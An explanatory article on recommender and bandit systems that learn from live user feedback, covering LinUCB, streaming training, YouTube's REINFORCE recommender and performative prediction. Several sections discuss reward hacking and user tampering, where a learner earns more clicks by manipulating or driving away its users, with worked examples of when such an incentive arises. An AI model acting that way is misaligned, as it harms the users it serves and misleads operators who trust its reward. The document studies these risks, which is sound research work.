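# Online learning from live user feedback in recommender and bandit systems

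## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn from its users?

Online learning means repeatedly updating a machine-learning model with data that arrives while the model is in use. For example, a news site can pick a headline for each visitor, record whether the visitor clicks, and use those records to adjust its later picks. Many recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos or products a service shows each person, work this way, as do some advertising systems and programming assistants.

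Most of the best-known AI systems do not learn from their users. Their developers train a model, fix its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) and release it. Users' actions don't change those weights until the developers train a new version. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this pattern "train-then-fix". The Go program AlphaGo, for example, had fixed weights when it beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work at the code editor company Cursor, observe that most providers of language models also train on static data and release a new model every few months. They describe their own product as an exception.

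Behdin and colleagues argue that a system that keeps receiving user feedback should never stop learning from it, and that doing so is a waste. Examples of such feedback are the clicks a recommender receives, the completed rides a ride-sharing platform counts, and the suggestions people accept from a coding assistant. One reason they give is that a recommender that keeps suggesting certain content changes its user's preferences, so a model fitted to the earlier preferences goes out of date.

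Unlike a Go program, which does not change the rules of Go by winning, a recommender can affect the people who supply its reward. A site that earns a point for each click can earn more by finding its readers better articles, but it could also earn more if its readers became people who click more readily. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a learner's incoming data caused by the learner's own outputs, and they note that machine-learning methods typically assume no such change will happen. Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that a fixed model is safer by saying that it degrades as the world changes unless people step in and retrain it. This seems right about staleness, but it does not address the risk that a learner kept up to date could earn more reward by changing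 the people who score it.

Evidence about users alone cannot show what training has reinforced. A user's tastes may change while she uses a service, but the recommendations may not be the cause, since tastes also change with age, friends and events. Even if the recommendations did cause the change, it may have brought the learner no reward, in which case no update pushed the learner towards causing such a change again.

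### Policies, rewards and experiments

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to show or do, given what it knows about the user and the situation. The reward is the number that training pushes the learner to increase. In the systems discussed here, a program computes the reward from user feedback, such as a click, a rating or an accepted suggestion, so it is always a stand-in for something else. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that arranges product carousels on the retailer Target's web pages and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A retailer presumably cares more about sales, and the paper lists rewards based on purchases as future work.

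A system gets feedback only on what it showed. It therefore needs exploration, which means choosing an option whose value is uncertain to learn about it. The crudest method, ε-greedy, makes a random choice on some fraction ε of visits and shows the apparent best option on the rest. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a push-message system that makes 10% of its choices at random. The drawback of exploration is that some users get a message chosen without good evidence that they will like it.

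Feedback is on-policy if it comes from the version of the policy that developers are currently updating, and off-policy if it comes from any other version. Some training methods need on-policy feedback. Jackson and colleagues explain that the formula Cursor uses to improve its code suggestions holds only for suggestions sampled from the current policy. Each update therefore makes the previous batch of feedback obsolete, and training cannot continue until the company deploys the new version and collects feedback from live users.

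Companies evaluate a new version of a service with an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions on separate groups of users. An ordinary A/B test keeps the split between the groups fixed. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) contrasts this with learning algorithms that shift people towards the better option as evidence accumulates. With either method, a version can get a higher click rate by serving its readers better or by making them more prone to click, and the click rate alone does not show which happened.

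Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, including through faults in how a program records the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases roughly into flawed reward signals and loosely constrained environments, though the boundary is fuzzy. A system that trains on live use can exploit every step from data collection to the reward calculation, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn about Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. For example, a phone layout that put headlines where thumbs land by accident would increase clicks without getting anyone to read more.

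User tampering means raising reward by changing the users who supply it instead of serving them better. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) introduced the term in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* to describe how a recommender might manipulate people's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. The site with the badly placed headlines is not tampering, because it does not change its readers.

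### The contextual bandit and LinUCB

Much of the practical work on learning from clicks uses a simple kind of learner called a contextual bandit. In each situation, it picks one option, receives the reward for that option only, and ignores any effect of its choice on later situations. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of slot machines can find out which one pays best only by playing them. The "context" is the information about the user and the options that the learner has before it picks.

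A standard example is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed at Yahoo and Princeton. It describes each visit by a list of numbers, x, and assumes that an article's chance of a click is a weighted sum of those numbers. For every article it stores a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list b, which starts at zero. A accumulates the contexts in which the article has appeared, and b accumulates the contexts in which it earned a reward. From these LinUCB estimates the article's weights, θ, and computes a score:

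score = x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), with θ = A⁻¹b

The left-hand term is the estimated chance of a click. The right-hand term is a bonus for uncertainty, large when the article has seldom appeared before users like this one. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, observes the reward r, and updates that article's records:

A ← A + xxᵀ and b ← b + rx

The number α sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Li and colleagues show how to choose α so that, under their assumptions, the true click rate differs from the estimate by no more than the bonus, with any chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, α is about 2.4. They add that values chosen this way may be more cautious than a real service needs, and in practice they tuned α on data.

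The arithmetic is easy to follow if every visitor looks alike, so that x is 1 and A is a single number starting at 1. In this example, α is 0.3. The site has shown article P 99 times and received 10 clicks, and has shown article Q 3 times and received none.

| Article | A | b | Estimate θ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, 99 showings, 10 clicks | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Q, 3 showings, no clicks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
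| Q after one more showing, with a click | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Q after one more showing, without a click | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

LinUCB shows Q, although nobody has ever clicked on it, because three showings are weak evidence. If a reader clicks this time, Q's score rises to about 0.33, far above P's. Without a click, the score falls to 0.134, still slightly above P's, so LinUCB shows Q again. Another showing without a click lowers it to 0.122, and LinUCB switches back to P. P's bonus then shrinks as the site keeps showing it, and if readers keep clicking on P one time in ten, LinUCB will show Q again after about 80 more showings of P.

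In a real system, x holds several numbers, and a click raises the article's score most for visitors with similar numbers. One person's click therefore changes what other people see. On a busy site, most people presumably both train the system and are affected by other people's feedback.

### The Yahoo front-page study

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records from the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. The panel featured one article at a time from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. For a random subset of visits, Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random and logged whether the visitor clicked. The team used about 4.7 million such visits from 1 May 2009 to tune the competing algorithms and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May to compare them.

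Yahoo's raw description of each user had more than 1,000 entries, covering gender, age band, location and many categories summarizing the person's activity on Yahoo's sites. Li and colleagues reduced it to six numbers. Five measured how closely the user resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by replaying a log of visits in which articles had been shown at random, rather than running it on live visitors. For each recorded visit, LinUCB picks an article. If the visitor saw that same article, the program keeps the event, records whether the visitor clicked, and lets LinUCB update. Otherwise it discards the event. With K articles in the pool, the random choice matches LinUCB's about once in K visits, so at around 20 articles, the size of the pool in Yahoo data from later that year, the method discards about 19 events in 20. The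 remaining events are a fair sample because chance alone decided which ones to keep. Li and colleagues proved that, on their assumptions, the replayed click rate is an unbiased estimate of the live one.

LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy program that ignored all information about the user. Most of that gain came from personalization. An ε-greedy program with the same six numbers and the same linear model gained 10.8%, so the uncertainty bonus would have added few clicks from ordinary visitors. The bonus made a larger difference on the traffic set aside for learning, where users may see worse articles so that the program can learn. There LinUCB gained 24.2% over the baseline, while the ε-greedy program with the linear model fell 1.2% below it. When the algorithms learned from only 1% of the data, a variant of LinUCB that shares some weights among articles gained 20.1%, against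 12% for the plain version. Sharing weights helps when each article has few clicks, because the program can use clicks on one article to make predictions about another.

In a second paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) checked the replay method against live traffic. They ran three bandit programs on Yahoo's front page and replayed logged random visits from the same days. The live and replayed click rates differed, partly because Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page. But they differed by a similar factor for each program, so the replay could compare the programs reliably. This is good evidence that the replay method is valid, although none of the three programs was LinUCB.

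LinUCB has remained in use since the Yahoo work. At Target, it chooses which of 18 candidate carousels fill seven places on a product page. In an A/B test of almost two weeks, Rath and colleagues found that it raised clicks per view by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app, compared with a fixed order. They write that nobody can compare bandit algorithms offline, because logs hold rewards only for what the deployed policy showed. This is a fair complaint about logs from a policy that never randomizes, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a slice of random traffic removes the difficulty. The operators of the push-message system in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* used their random 10% to replay candidate rewards, much as Yahoo had done.

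### The assumption of unchanging users

All of this depends on users responding in the same way over time. LinUCB assumes that each article has a fixed but unknown set of weights. The proof behind the replay test requires the stronger assumption that every visit, together with the clicks each article would have received on it, is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. This implies that users' responses do not depend on what the system showed them before. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, draw the contextual bandit as a causal diagram with no arrow from the system's action to the next situation.

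Treating visits as independent is sensible when they come from different users, and Li and colleagues defend the assumption as reasonable in that case. But a front page also has regular readers. The follow-up paper by Li and colleagues concedes that a returning reader's visits are not independent, and that a reader who keeps seeing the same article probably becomes less likely to click on it. They therefore counted consecutive views of one article as a single visit. Here an earlier recommendation affects a later click, but the effect is harmless. Someone who has already read a story, or passed it over, has little reason to open it, and her tastes may not have changed. Gazi and colleagues go further and judge that a sequence of decisions about the same person is unlikely to fit the contextual-bandit model at all.

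When the assumption fails, LinUCB's estimates lag behind readers' current preferences, partly because the sums in A and b give every showing equal weight, however old. Suppose that after P's first 99 showings, its click rate doubles to 20%. After another 100 showings, A is 200, b is 30, and the estimate is 0.15, halfway between the old rate and the new one. Target's system avoids much of this lag by retraining every day on a recent window of data, so old clicks drop out. This lets the model follow changes in preferences, but it doesn't distinguish seasonal changes from those the carousels themselves caused.

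The description of the user, x, will capture only some of the effects of past recommendations. Yahoo's included a summary of what the person had read on Yahoo, which earlier recommendations had presumably shaped. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the pictures. Their click logs are identical. Bob's log would also be the same if the three articles had given him a real interest in politics.

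Regret, the usual measure of a bandit algorithm's success, can miss the algorithm's effect on its users. It is the gap between the reward the algorithm collects and the reward it would have collected by picking the best option on every visit. The standard calculation assumes that the algorithm's earlier choices don't affect later visits. If its choices in March made readers less curious in April, the best attainable reward for April would fall too, and regret could stay low.

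The replay test has the same limit. Before each logged click, the reader had seen articles that chance or Yahoo's existing software had picked, not weeks of LinUCB's choices. The 12.5% gain therefore came entirely from matching articles to readers as they already were. The test could not detect whether LinUCB would have changed readers over a longer run, for better or worse.

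## How quickly does a click change the model?

As specified, LinUCB updates its records after showing each article and before picking the next. Few large services learn that fast, although many appear to. Suppose someone watches a cooking video and the next page offers three more. The model may be using the same weights it has had for weeks, in which case the page changed because the model received a longer viewing history as input. If the viewer deletes that history, the effect disappears.

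### Four arrangements

Four arrangements can all make a service look responsive, but feedback alters different things in each.

| Arrangement | What a click alters | Rough delay | Does training continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with fresh history | The model's input for that user | None | No |
| Periodic retraining on logs | The weights | Hours to days | Yes, in batches |
| Streaming training | The weights | Minutes | Yes |
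| Bandit updated after each decision | The estimated reward of the option shown, and the uncertainty about it | None, in principle | Yes |

When a model's weights are fixed, a click provides information about one person but does not act as continuing reward, because no update makes the choice that earned the click more likely for anyone else. Behdin and colleagues grant that the context a model carries along could in principle work as a kind of learning, but they consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough for exploration or for working out which earlier choice led to a reward.

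Retraining, streaming and bandit updates all count as continuing reward, because each adapts the model to its users' feedback. A model that retrains every night on the day's clicks adapts more slowly than one updated after each click. The choice of algorithm doesn't determine how often a company updates its model. Target's carousel system uses LinUCB, a bandit algorithm, but retrains once a day, so in practice it belongs with periodic retraining.

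In many of these systems, a click is strictly a label rather than a reward. Developers train a model to predict clicks, and other software shows the items with high predictions. An update after a click raises the prediction for similar cases, making similar choices more likely, much as a reward would. But the training objective is accuracy, which the model can achieve as easily for a reader who never clicks as for one who always does. LinUCB's weights are also fitted to predict clicks, although the algorithm as a whole is designed to collect them.

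### Monolith, a streaming system

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a streaming system at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, and names BytePlus Recommend as a product that uses it. A Monolith model has embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each user, each item and many other things, and a neural network that combines those lists into a prediction. The model usually takes up several terabytes, most of it tables.

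A click passes through five steps:

1. The serving copy of the model ranks items for a user. The system writes the features behind that ranking, meaning the facts about the user and the items, to one queue. When the user clicks, likes or buys something, the system writes the action to another.
2. A program called the joiner pairs each action with the features of the request that led to it. Records arrive out of order, so every request has a unique key. People may also buy something days after they saw it. The joiner therefore keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk, and checks the disk when memory has no match.
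3. Most items get no click, so the system discards some of the unclicked examples to stop them from swamping the rest.
4. A training program reads the finished examples as they arrive and updates a separate training copy of the model.
5. At intervals, the system copies the new numbers from the training copy to the serving copy, which continues to answer requests meanwhile.

Discarding some unclicked examples makes clicks look more common than they are, so the serving model has to correct for this. Suppose users click one in every 100 items shown, and the system keeps a tenth of the other 99. The training data then contain 9.9 unclicked examples for every click, and the model learns odds of 1 to 9.9. Dividing those odds by ten restores the true odds of 1 to 99.

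Monolith does the copying in the last step at two speeds. Only a small fraction of the table entries change in any short period, so Monolith keeps a list of those entries and copies them about once a minute. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 changed entries come to about 400 megabytes. The network's weights change more slowly, and Monolith copies them once a day, when traffic is low. A click can therefore change the numbers for one user and one video within minutes, while the network that uses those numbers stays the same until the next day. Monolith uses the same entry for the video whoever the viewer is, so the click can also affect what other people see a few minutes later.

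Liu and colleagues tested how much update speed matters in a simulation on seven days of public advertising data. They trained a model on five days and then went through the last two in pieces, predicting the clicks in each piece before training on it. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. Guessing gives 50%. A batch model without updates scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, though updating every five hours already gave about two thirds of the gain from updating every half hour.

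The live test compared streaming with batch training on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Streaming did better on all seven days, with an "AUC improvement" of between 14.0% and 18.1%. Liu and colleagues give no formula for this percentage, which could be read in at least two ways. For a batch model with an AUC of 75%, a 16% gain would mean 87% if measured against the whole AUC, or 79% if measured against only the part above the 50% expected from guessing, a convention in some research on click prediction. The second reading seems more plausible because the first implies an enormous jump. Even so, the half-hourly gain in the simulation is only about 1.3% on that measure, less than a tenth of the live figure.

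Liu and colleagues do not say when the batch model was last retrained, so its age may explain the difference. They also do not report whether people clicked or bought more. The test is good evidence that streaming improved this model's click predictions, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues justify streaming by arguing that a user's interests can shift from one topic to another within minutes. They treat these shifts as something the model has to follow and do not ask whether recommendations cause some of them.

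### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a slower system that trains directly on reward. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to raise its total reward over a sequence of choices. The model was one of many programs at YouTube that selected candidate videos. A separate model ranked the candidates before anyone saw them.

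The system summarizes each user's recent history as a list of numbers, called the state, which a neural network updates with each new event. The policy uses the state to compute a probability of nominating each of millions of videos. If the user doesn't click a recommendation, its reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward reflects what the user did. The total credited to a recommendation also includes rewards from the following 4 to 10 hours. Unlike a contextual bandit, this system therefore accounts for some later effects of its choices, though not for effects that take days to appear.

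REINFORCE, the training method, changes the weights in proportion to

R × ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks video a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make that pick more likely. The more reward followed a pick, the further the update moves the weights in that direction.

This formula requires on-policy data, and YouTube could not supply them. The system collected logs every several hours, and the model went through many updates before engineers deployed a new version. Some logs also came from entirely different recommenders. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by an importance weight:

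w = π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where β is the probability that the older policies would have shown the video. If the old policy showed a video with probability 0.1 and the new one would show it with probability 0.3, the weight is 3. In 1,000 similar visits, the old policy showed that video about 100 times, whereas the new one would show it about 300 times, so each record has to stand for three. A video that the old policy showed twice as often as the new one would gets a weight of one half.

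Without the weight, a new model tends to favour the items the old one showed often. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points, with an old policy that favoured the worst. A new policy trained on the old policy's logs without the weight picks each item in proportion to the item's value times how often the old policy showed it. By that formula, the best item gets under 5% of the picks, while the items worth 5 and 6 points get almost 14% each. With the weight, the new policy settled on the best item.

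YouTube used an approximate weight. An exact one would also multiply in the ratio for every later recommendation, and ten ratios of 3 multiply to 59,049, so a few records would outweigh the rest. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the video itself. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this corrects for which video the old policies picked in a given state, but not for how often the new policy would lead users to that state. An exact weight would correct for both. The omission matters here because recommendations can change users and so put them in a different state.

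Even the ratio for one video is an estimate. YouTube could not log β because its engineers did not control many of the recommenders involved, and some of those made no random choices. Instead, a second part of the network estimated β from the logged choices. Chen and colleagues also capped the weights at about 20, because a rarely shown video that happened to do well could otherwise dominate the training.

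They tested the parts one at a time on live users:

- Adding the importance weight increased the number of videos people viewed by 0.53%, with no significant change in viewing time. The share of nominations from outside the most frequently nominated videos nearly tripled.
- A further correction took account of the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once, so there is little point in making a likely video even likelier. It increased viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.
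- Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 150 reduced viewing time by 0.52%.
- Choosing videos partly at random for 5% of users, and training on the results, increased viewing time by 0.07%.

Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. The evidence for this seems weak, since people didn't spend measurably more time watching. The correction for showing several videos then moved views and watch time in opposite directions, so at least one of them is a poor guide to enjoyment.

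The results are solid evidence that correcting for old policies changes what a recommender nominates and slightly increases viewing, but much weaker evidence about a learner's long-run effect on its users. Rawat notes that the experiments never separately tested whether counting later rewards helped. Most of the tests also gave the new model only a small share of users, so nearly all its training data came from users served by the previous model, and it had little chance to learn from changes it had caused.

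YouTube's system combined two of the four arrangements. A newly watched video could change the user's state, and therefore the next nominations, without any training. It could also change the model's weights, but more slowly, because the model trained on new events with a lag of up to a day.

### How common is learning in service?

Five years after that system, real-time bandit updates were still unusual at this scale. Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) write in *Online Matching* that existing systems mostly train in batches and serve users with fixed parameters. Their own system, also at YouTube, tries out new videos with a variant of LinUCB. The original LinUCB would have had to score millions of videos for each request and invert a matrix for each video. It would also have had to process feedback one response at a time when many viewers responded to the same video at once.

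Yi and colleagues avoided this by splitting the work between an offline model and a bandit that updates in real time. The offline model sorts users into overlapping groups and links each group to a limited set of promising videos. The bandit updates only the numbers attached to those links, and many machines can update them separately. The bandit can therefore react quickly, but it can only choose among videos that the slower offline model has selected.

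Rawat's survey covers reinforcement learning in working businesses. It excludes games and robotics and treats language models as a separate case. Rawat finds few deployments, fewer still with adequate documentation, and almost all of them at a handful of very large companies. The learner typically controls one narrow part of an older system, and its measured gain is around one or two percent or less.

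These systems learn at very different speeds. The ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers with passengers every two seconds, and every ten seconds it updates its estimates of how much a driver can expect to earn from each location. A Facebook system that decides whether to send a notification first learned from its predecessor's logs. Facebook then released it to a fraction of users, with some exploration, and retrained it daily on the data it generated. In A/B tests, such a system initially performs as well as the old one and improves as its data become on-policy.

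Meta's advertising bidder was trained once on rewards from live auctions and does not learn while in service. A poorly trained bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, so engineers added small random variations to the existing bids for two weeks and trained offline on the logs. They then deployed only the tuned settings of the existing bidding rule, for a gain of about 0.17%.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender trained entirely on existing logs, partly because logs allow batch training without the fast infrastructure that online learning needs. It refines YouTube's method by keeping the ratios for several later recommendations as well as the current one. According to Matveev and colleagues, two deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC,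 do train on-policy, but they are trained to agree with a reward model, a separate model that scores recommendations, rather than to maximize long-term reward. On-policy training therefore does not always use rewards from live users.

The documented cases suggest that feedback usually reaches the weights in batches, after hours or days. Some companies update within seconds or minutes, but they have had to build special systems to do it. This evidence doesn't show what percentage of services learn from their users, because companies don't have to publish what they run, and Rawat's survey leaves out click predictors such as Monolith's, which are probably far more common than reinforcement learners.

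### The argument for continual learning

Behdin and colleagues think this caution wastes useful feedback. They consider what they call measurable deployment, in which a system has limited capacity and still receives a reward signal after release. They define a learning problem as continual if the best learners for it never stop learning. A program that has solved checkers can stop, because no further experience can improve its policy. A recommender or a ride-matching system operates in a world too complicated for it to find the best policy in practice. Its situation also keeps changing because of its own actions, outside events, new goals set by its owners, and cases that nobody foresaw. The reward measures how well it is doing in each new situation, so a learner that ignores the reward will do worse than one that keeps learning from it.

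The best commercial example Behdin and colleagues cite is Lyft, which began updating its matching of drivers and riders from live results in 2021. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft first compared the new system extensively with the old method by alternating the two in service. The new system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Behdin and colleagues also cite Cursor, which updates its suggestion model several times a day.

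Companies already retrain their models periodically, and Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to keep learning. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, and would prefer the system itself to decide when and how to update. In their experiment, a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a continual learner beats a policy that never updates. This unsurprising result doesn't show how much a continual learner gains over one that retrains every night. The Monolith simulation comes closer to answering that question, and there updating every five hours gave most of the benefit.

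Companies also have practical reasons to go slowly. Exploration can give users a worse experience, so companies limit it, and Yi and colleagues give 1% of daily traffic as a typical limit. Chen and colleagues ruled out purely random choices on YouTube because these would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations. Gazi and colleagues warn that when health apps decide when to send prompts, badly chosen messages can make people delete the app, and then the system can no longer learn from them or help them. Gazi and colleagues also describe a more gradual practice in which a system learns while in use, and people analyse the data between deployments and then release a revised version.

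Constant updating also complicates testing. Chen and colleagues note that each new production model supplies the training data for the next experiment, so later results are not comparable with the earlier system. Engineers may also be reluctant to hand over control. Behdin and colleagues quote Lyft's team: "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner malfunctions.

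The argument also depends on a reward signal that can be trusted. The paper discusses broken sensors and missing feedback, and it lists click-through rates among the signals that are reliable enough, even though a system can raise its click rate by making readers more prone to click.

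## When would a learner gain by changing its users?

Changing a user usually lowers the learner's reward at first. To turn a reader into a cycling enthusiast, a news site has to show her cycling articles before she wants to click on them, and it loses clicks in the meantime. The site gains overall if the change later brings in more clicks than it lost. Training pushes the learner towards such changes only if the learner gets credit for those later clicks.

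### Two ways for an audience to change

Krueger and colleagues divide auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) into two forms. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, so its audience changes even if no reader changes her mind. Concept shift is a change in what a given user responds to. Psychologists have found that seeing a false news story makes people more likely to believe it, and Krueger and colleagues presume that it also makes them more interested in such stories. Concept shift includes preference shift, but a user's responses can also change while her tastes stay the same, as when she skips a story because she has already read it.

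A learner can gain from losing some of its users, depending on how developers compute the reward. Suppose 100 people each visit a site once a day. Half of them click on 60% of their visits and the other half on 20%, so the site gets 40 clicks a day and a click rate of 40%. If all the users who click less leave, the click rate rises to 60%, but the number of clicks falls to 30. Driving those users away would therefore raise the reward if it were the click rate, but lower it if it were the total number of clicks.

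ADS can also be good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen. They call a shift desirable if it serves the designers' goal, which here is fewer crashes. But the reward may not match that goal. If developers scored the system on whether each predicted crash took place, every successful warning would count as a mistake.

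A harmful shift can likewise bring the learner no reward. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for asthma patients. Their risk was low because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively, the patients would do worse. The prediction would also become less accurate, so training for accuracy would not favour this shift.

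### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues separate three questions about any behaviour that might earn reward:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, measured by reward or accuracy.
- It is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
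- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

If some users are harder to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive them away. A myopic learner, trained only on the reward that immediately follows each choice, may never learn to do this because its training doesn't account for which users return later. The incentive still exists, but it is hidden from the learner. Developers also hide incentives in more familiar ways. For example, they keep test questions out of a model's training data because the model could get a better score by memorizing them.

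A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals. It may be unable to work out which recommendations drive people away, or it may get more reward by changing the interests of the people who stay. The absence of manipulation is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, since a larger model or longer training might produce the behaviour. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues built very simple test environments, so that any learner could act on the incentive if its training revealed it.

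A learner may still change its users as a side effect even when its incentive to do so is hidden. Hiding the incentive also gives the learner no reason to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often good, because people also change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence. A learner rewarded for keeping preferences fixed could gain by withholding such arguments from users.

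### An example with two items

Suppose a service shows one user either item A or item B on each visit. Her probability of clicking on A stays at 0.5. Her probability of clicking on B starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 each time the service shows her B, up to 0.8. The table compares showing only B with showing only A.

| Visit | Chance of a click on B | Expected clicks so far, B only | Expected clicks so far, A only |
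|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

B's total reward is lower for the first two visits, equal after three and higher from the fourth. A learner therefore gains by showing B from the start if it plans at least four visits ahead and has an accurate model of how the user responds. Many reinforcement learners have no fixed horizon and give each visit's reward a fixed fraction of the weight of the previous visit's. Over an endless series of visits, such a learner gains from B if that fraction is above about 0.52.

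A myopic learner, which counts only the next click, shows A if it knows the current probabilities, because the chance of a click is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. But if it explores, it will sometimes show B at random. Showing B twice raises its chance of a click to 0.6, so B becomes the better choice even for a myopic learner. The learner keeps showing B, and the chance of a click rises to 0.8.

The recommendations changed the user, but no update rewarded the learner for causing the change. The first exploratory showing received 0.4 clicks on average, fewer than A would have received, and the learner never credited that showing with the later clicks.

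The definition of a pursued incentive refers only to behaviour, and a myopic learner that drifts also ends up performing the behaviour that changes the user. The planner differs in that it systematically shows B while A is still more likely to get a click, which the myopic learner does only by chance. Once the probability for B has passed 0.5, the two learners make the same choices, so no one can tell from logs that start at that point which learner produced them.

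Drift also depends on how the learner estimates appeal, how often it explores, and how long the user's new interest lasts. The myopic learner in the example always used the current probabilities. If it instead estimated B's appeal by averaging over every showing, as LinUCB does, its average after two showings would be about 0.45, and it would go back to A. It would need four showings to reach an average of 0.55. Exploration may also be too rare. If the learner picks at random on 10% of visits, it shows B by chance about once in 20 visits, so two showings take about 40 visits. If the user's new interest in B faded between showings, B might never overtake A.

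*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models this kind of drift mathematically. Its contextual bandit treats each user's tastes as fixed and estimates them from her ratings, but each recommendation moves her tastes a small step towards the item shown. The steps shrink over time, to reflect that early experiences tend to shape people's tastes most. Under certain conditions, the bandit still learns what users like. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a recommender has left its users' tastes unchanged.

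Lankireddy and colleagues also found that a bandit that explores less, and more often shows what already looks best, can polarize users' preferences. Exploration starts the drift in the example with two items, but in their model it keeps tastes from narrowing by exposing users to a wider range of items. The model assumes that people's preferences move towards whatever they see, so the analysis can't show that this happens.

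A learner can also gain in the long run by changing users in ways they would welcome. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple model of boredom in which watching time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span. After each video, the attention span halves and then grows by the video's quality. Doubling the quality of every video doubles watching time at first and quadruples it once attention spans have grown. A myopic learner would miss two thirds of the long-run gain, so a long horizon can reward better service as well as manipulation.

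### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory of models that affect their own data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea back at least to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can in principle allow for its own effect and still come true, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

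In the modern theory, θ stands for the parameters of a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from putting that model into service. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D, where a loss measures how badly the model did in one case. The theory defines two kinds of solution:

stable: θ_S minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ

optimal: θ_O minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

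A stable model is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Finding an optimal model requires comparing each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

In the example with two items, the candidate policies are "always show A" and "always show B", and the loss is 1 for each visit without a click. D(θ) describes a user who has seen only policy θ's choices for long enough that her responses have settled.

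| Policy in service | Chance of a click on A | Chance of a click on B | Better item for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |

Both policies are stable, because each shows the better item for the user it has produced. Only "always B" is optimal, with a click rate of 0.8 against 0.5 for "always A". The myopic learner behaves like repeated retraining. It chooses the best item for the user as she is, so it stays at A until exploration moves it to B. The planner searches for the optimal policy by accounting for how each one would change her, so it chooses B for its effect on her.

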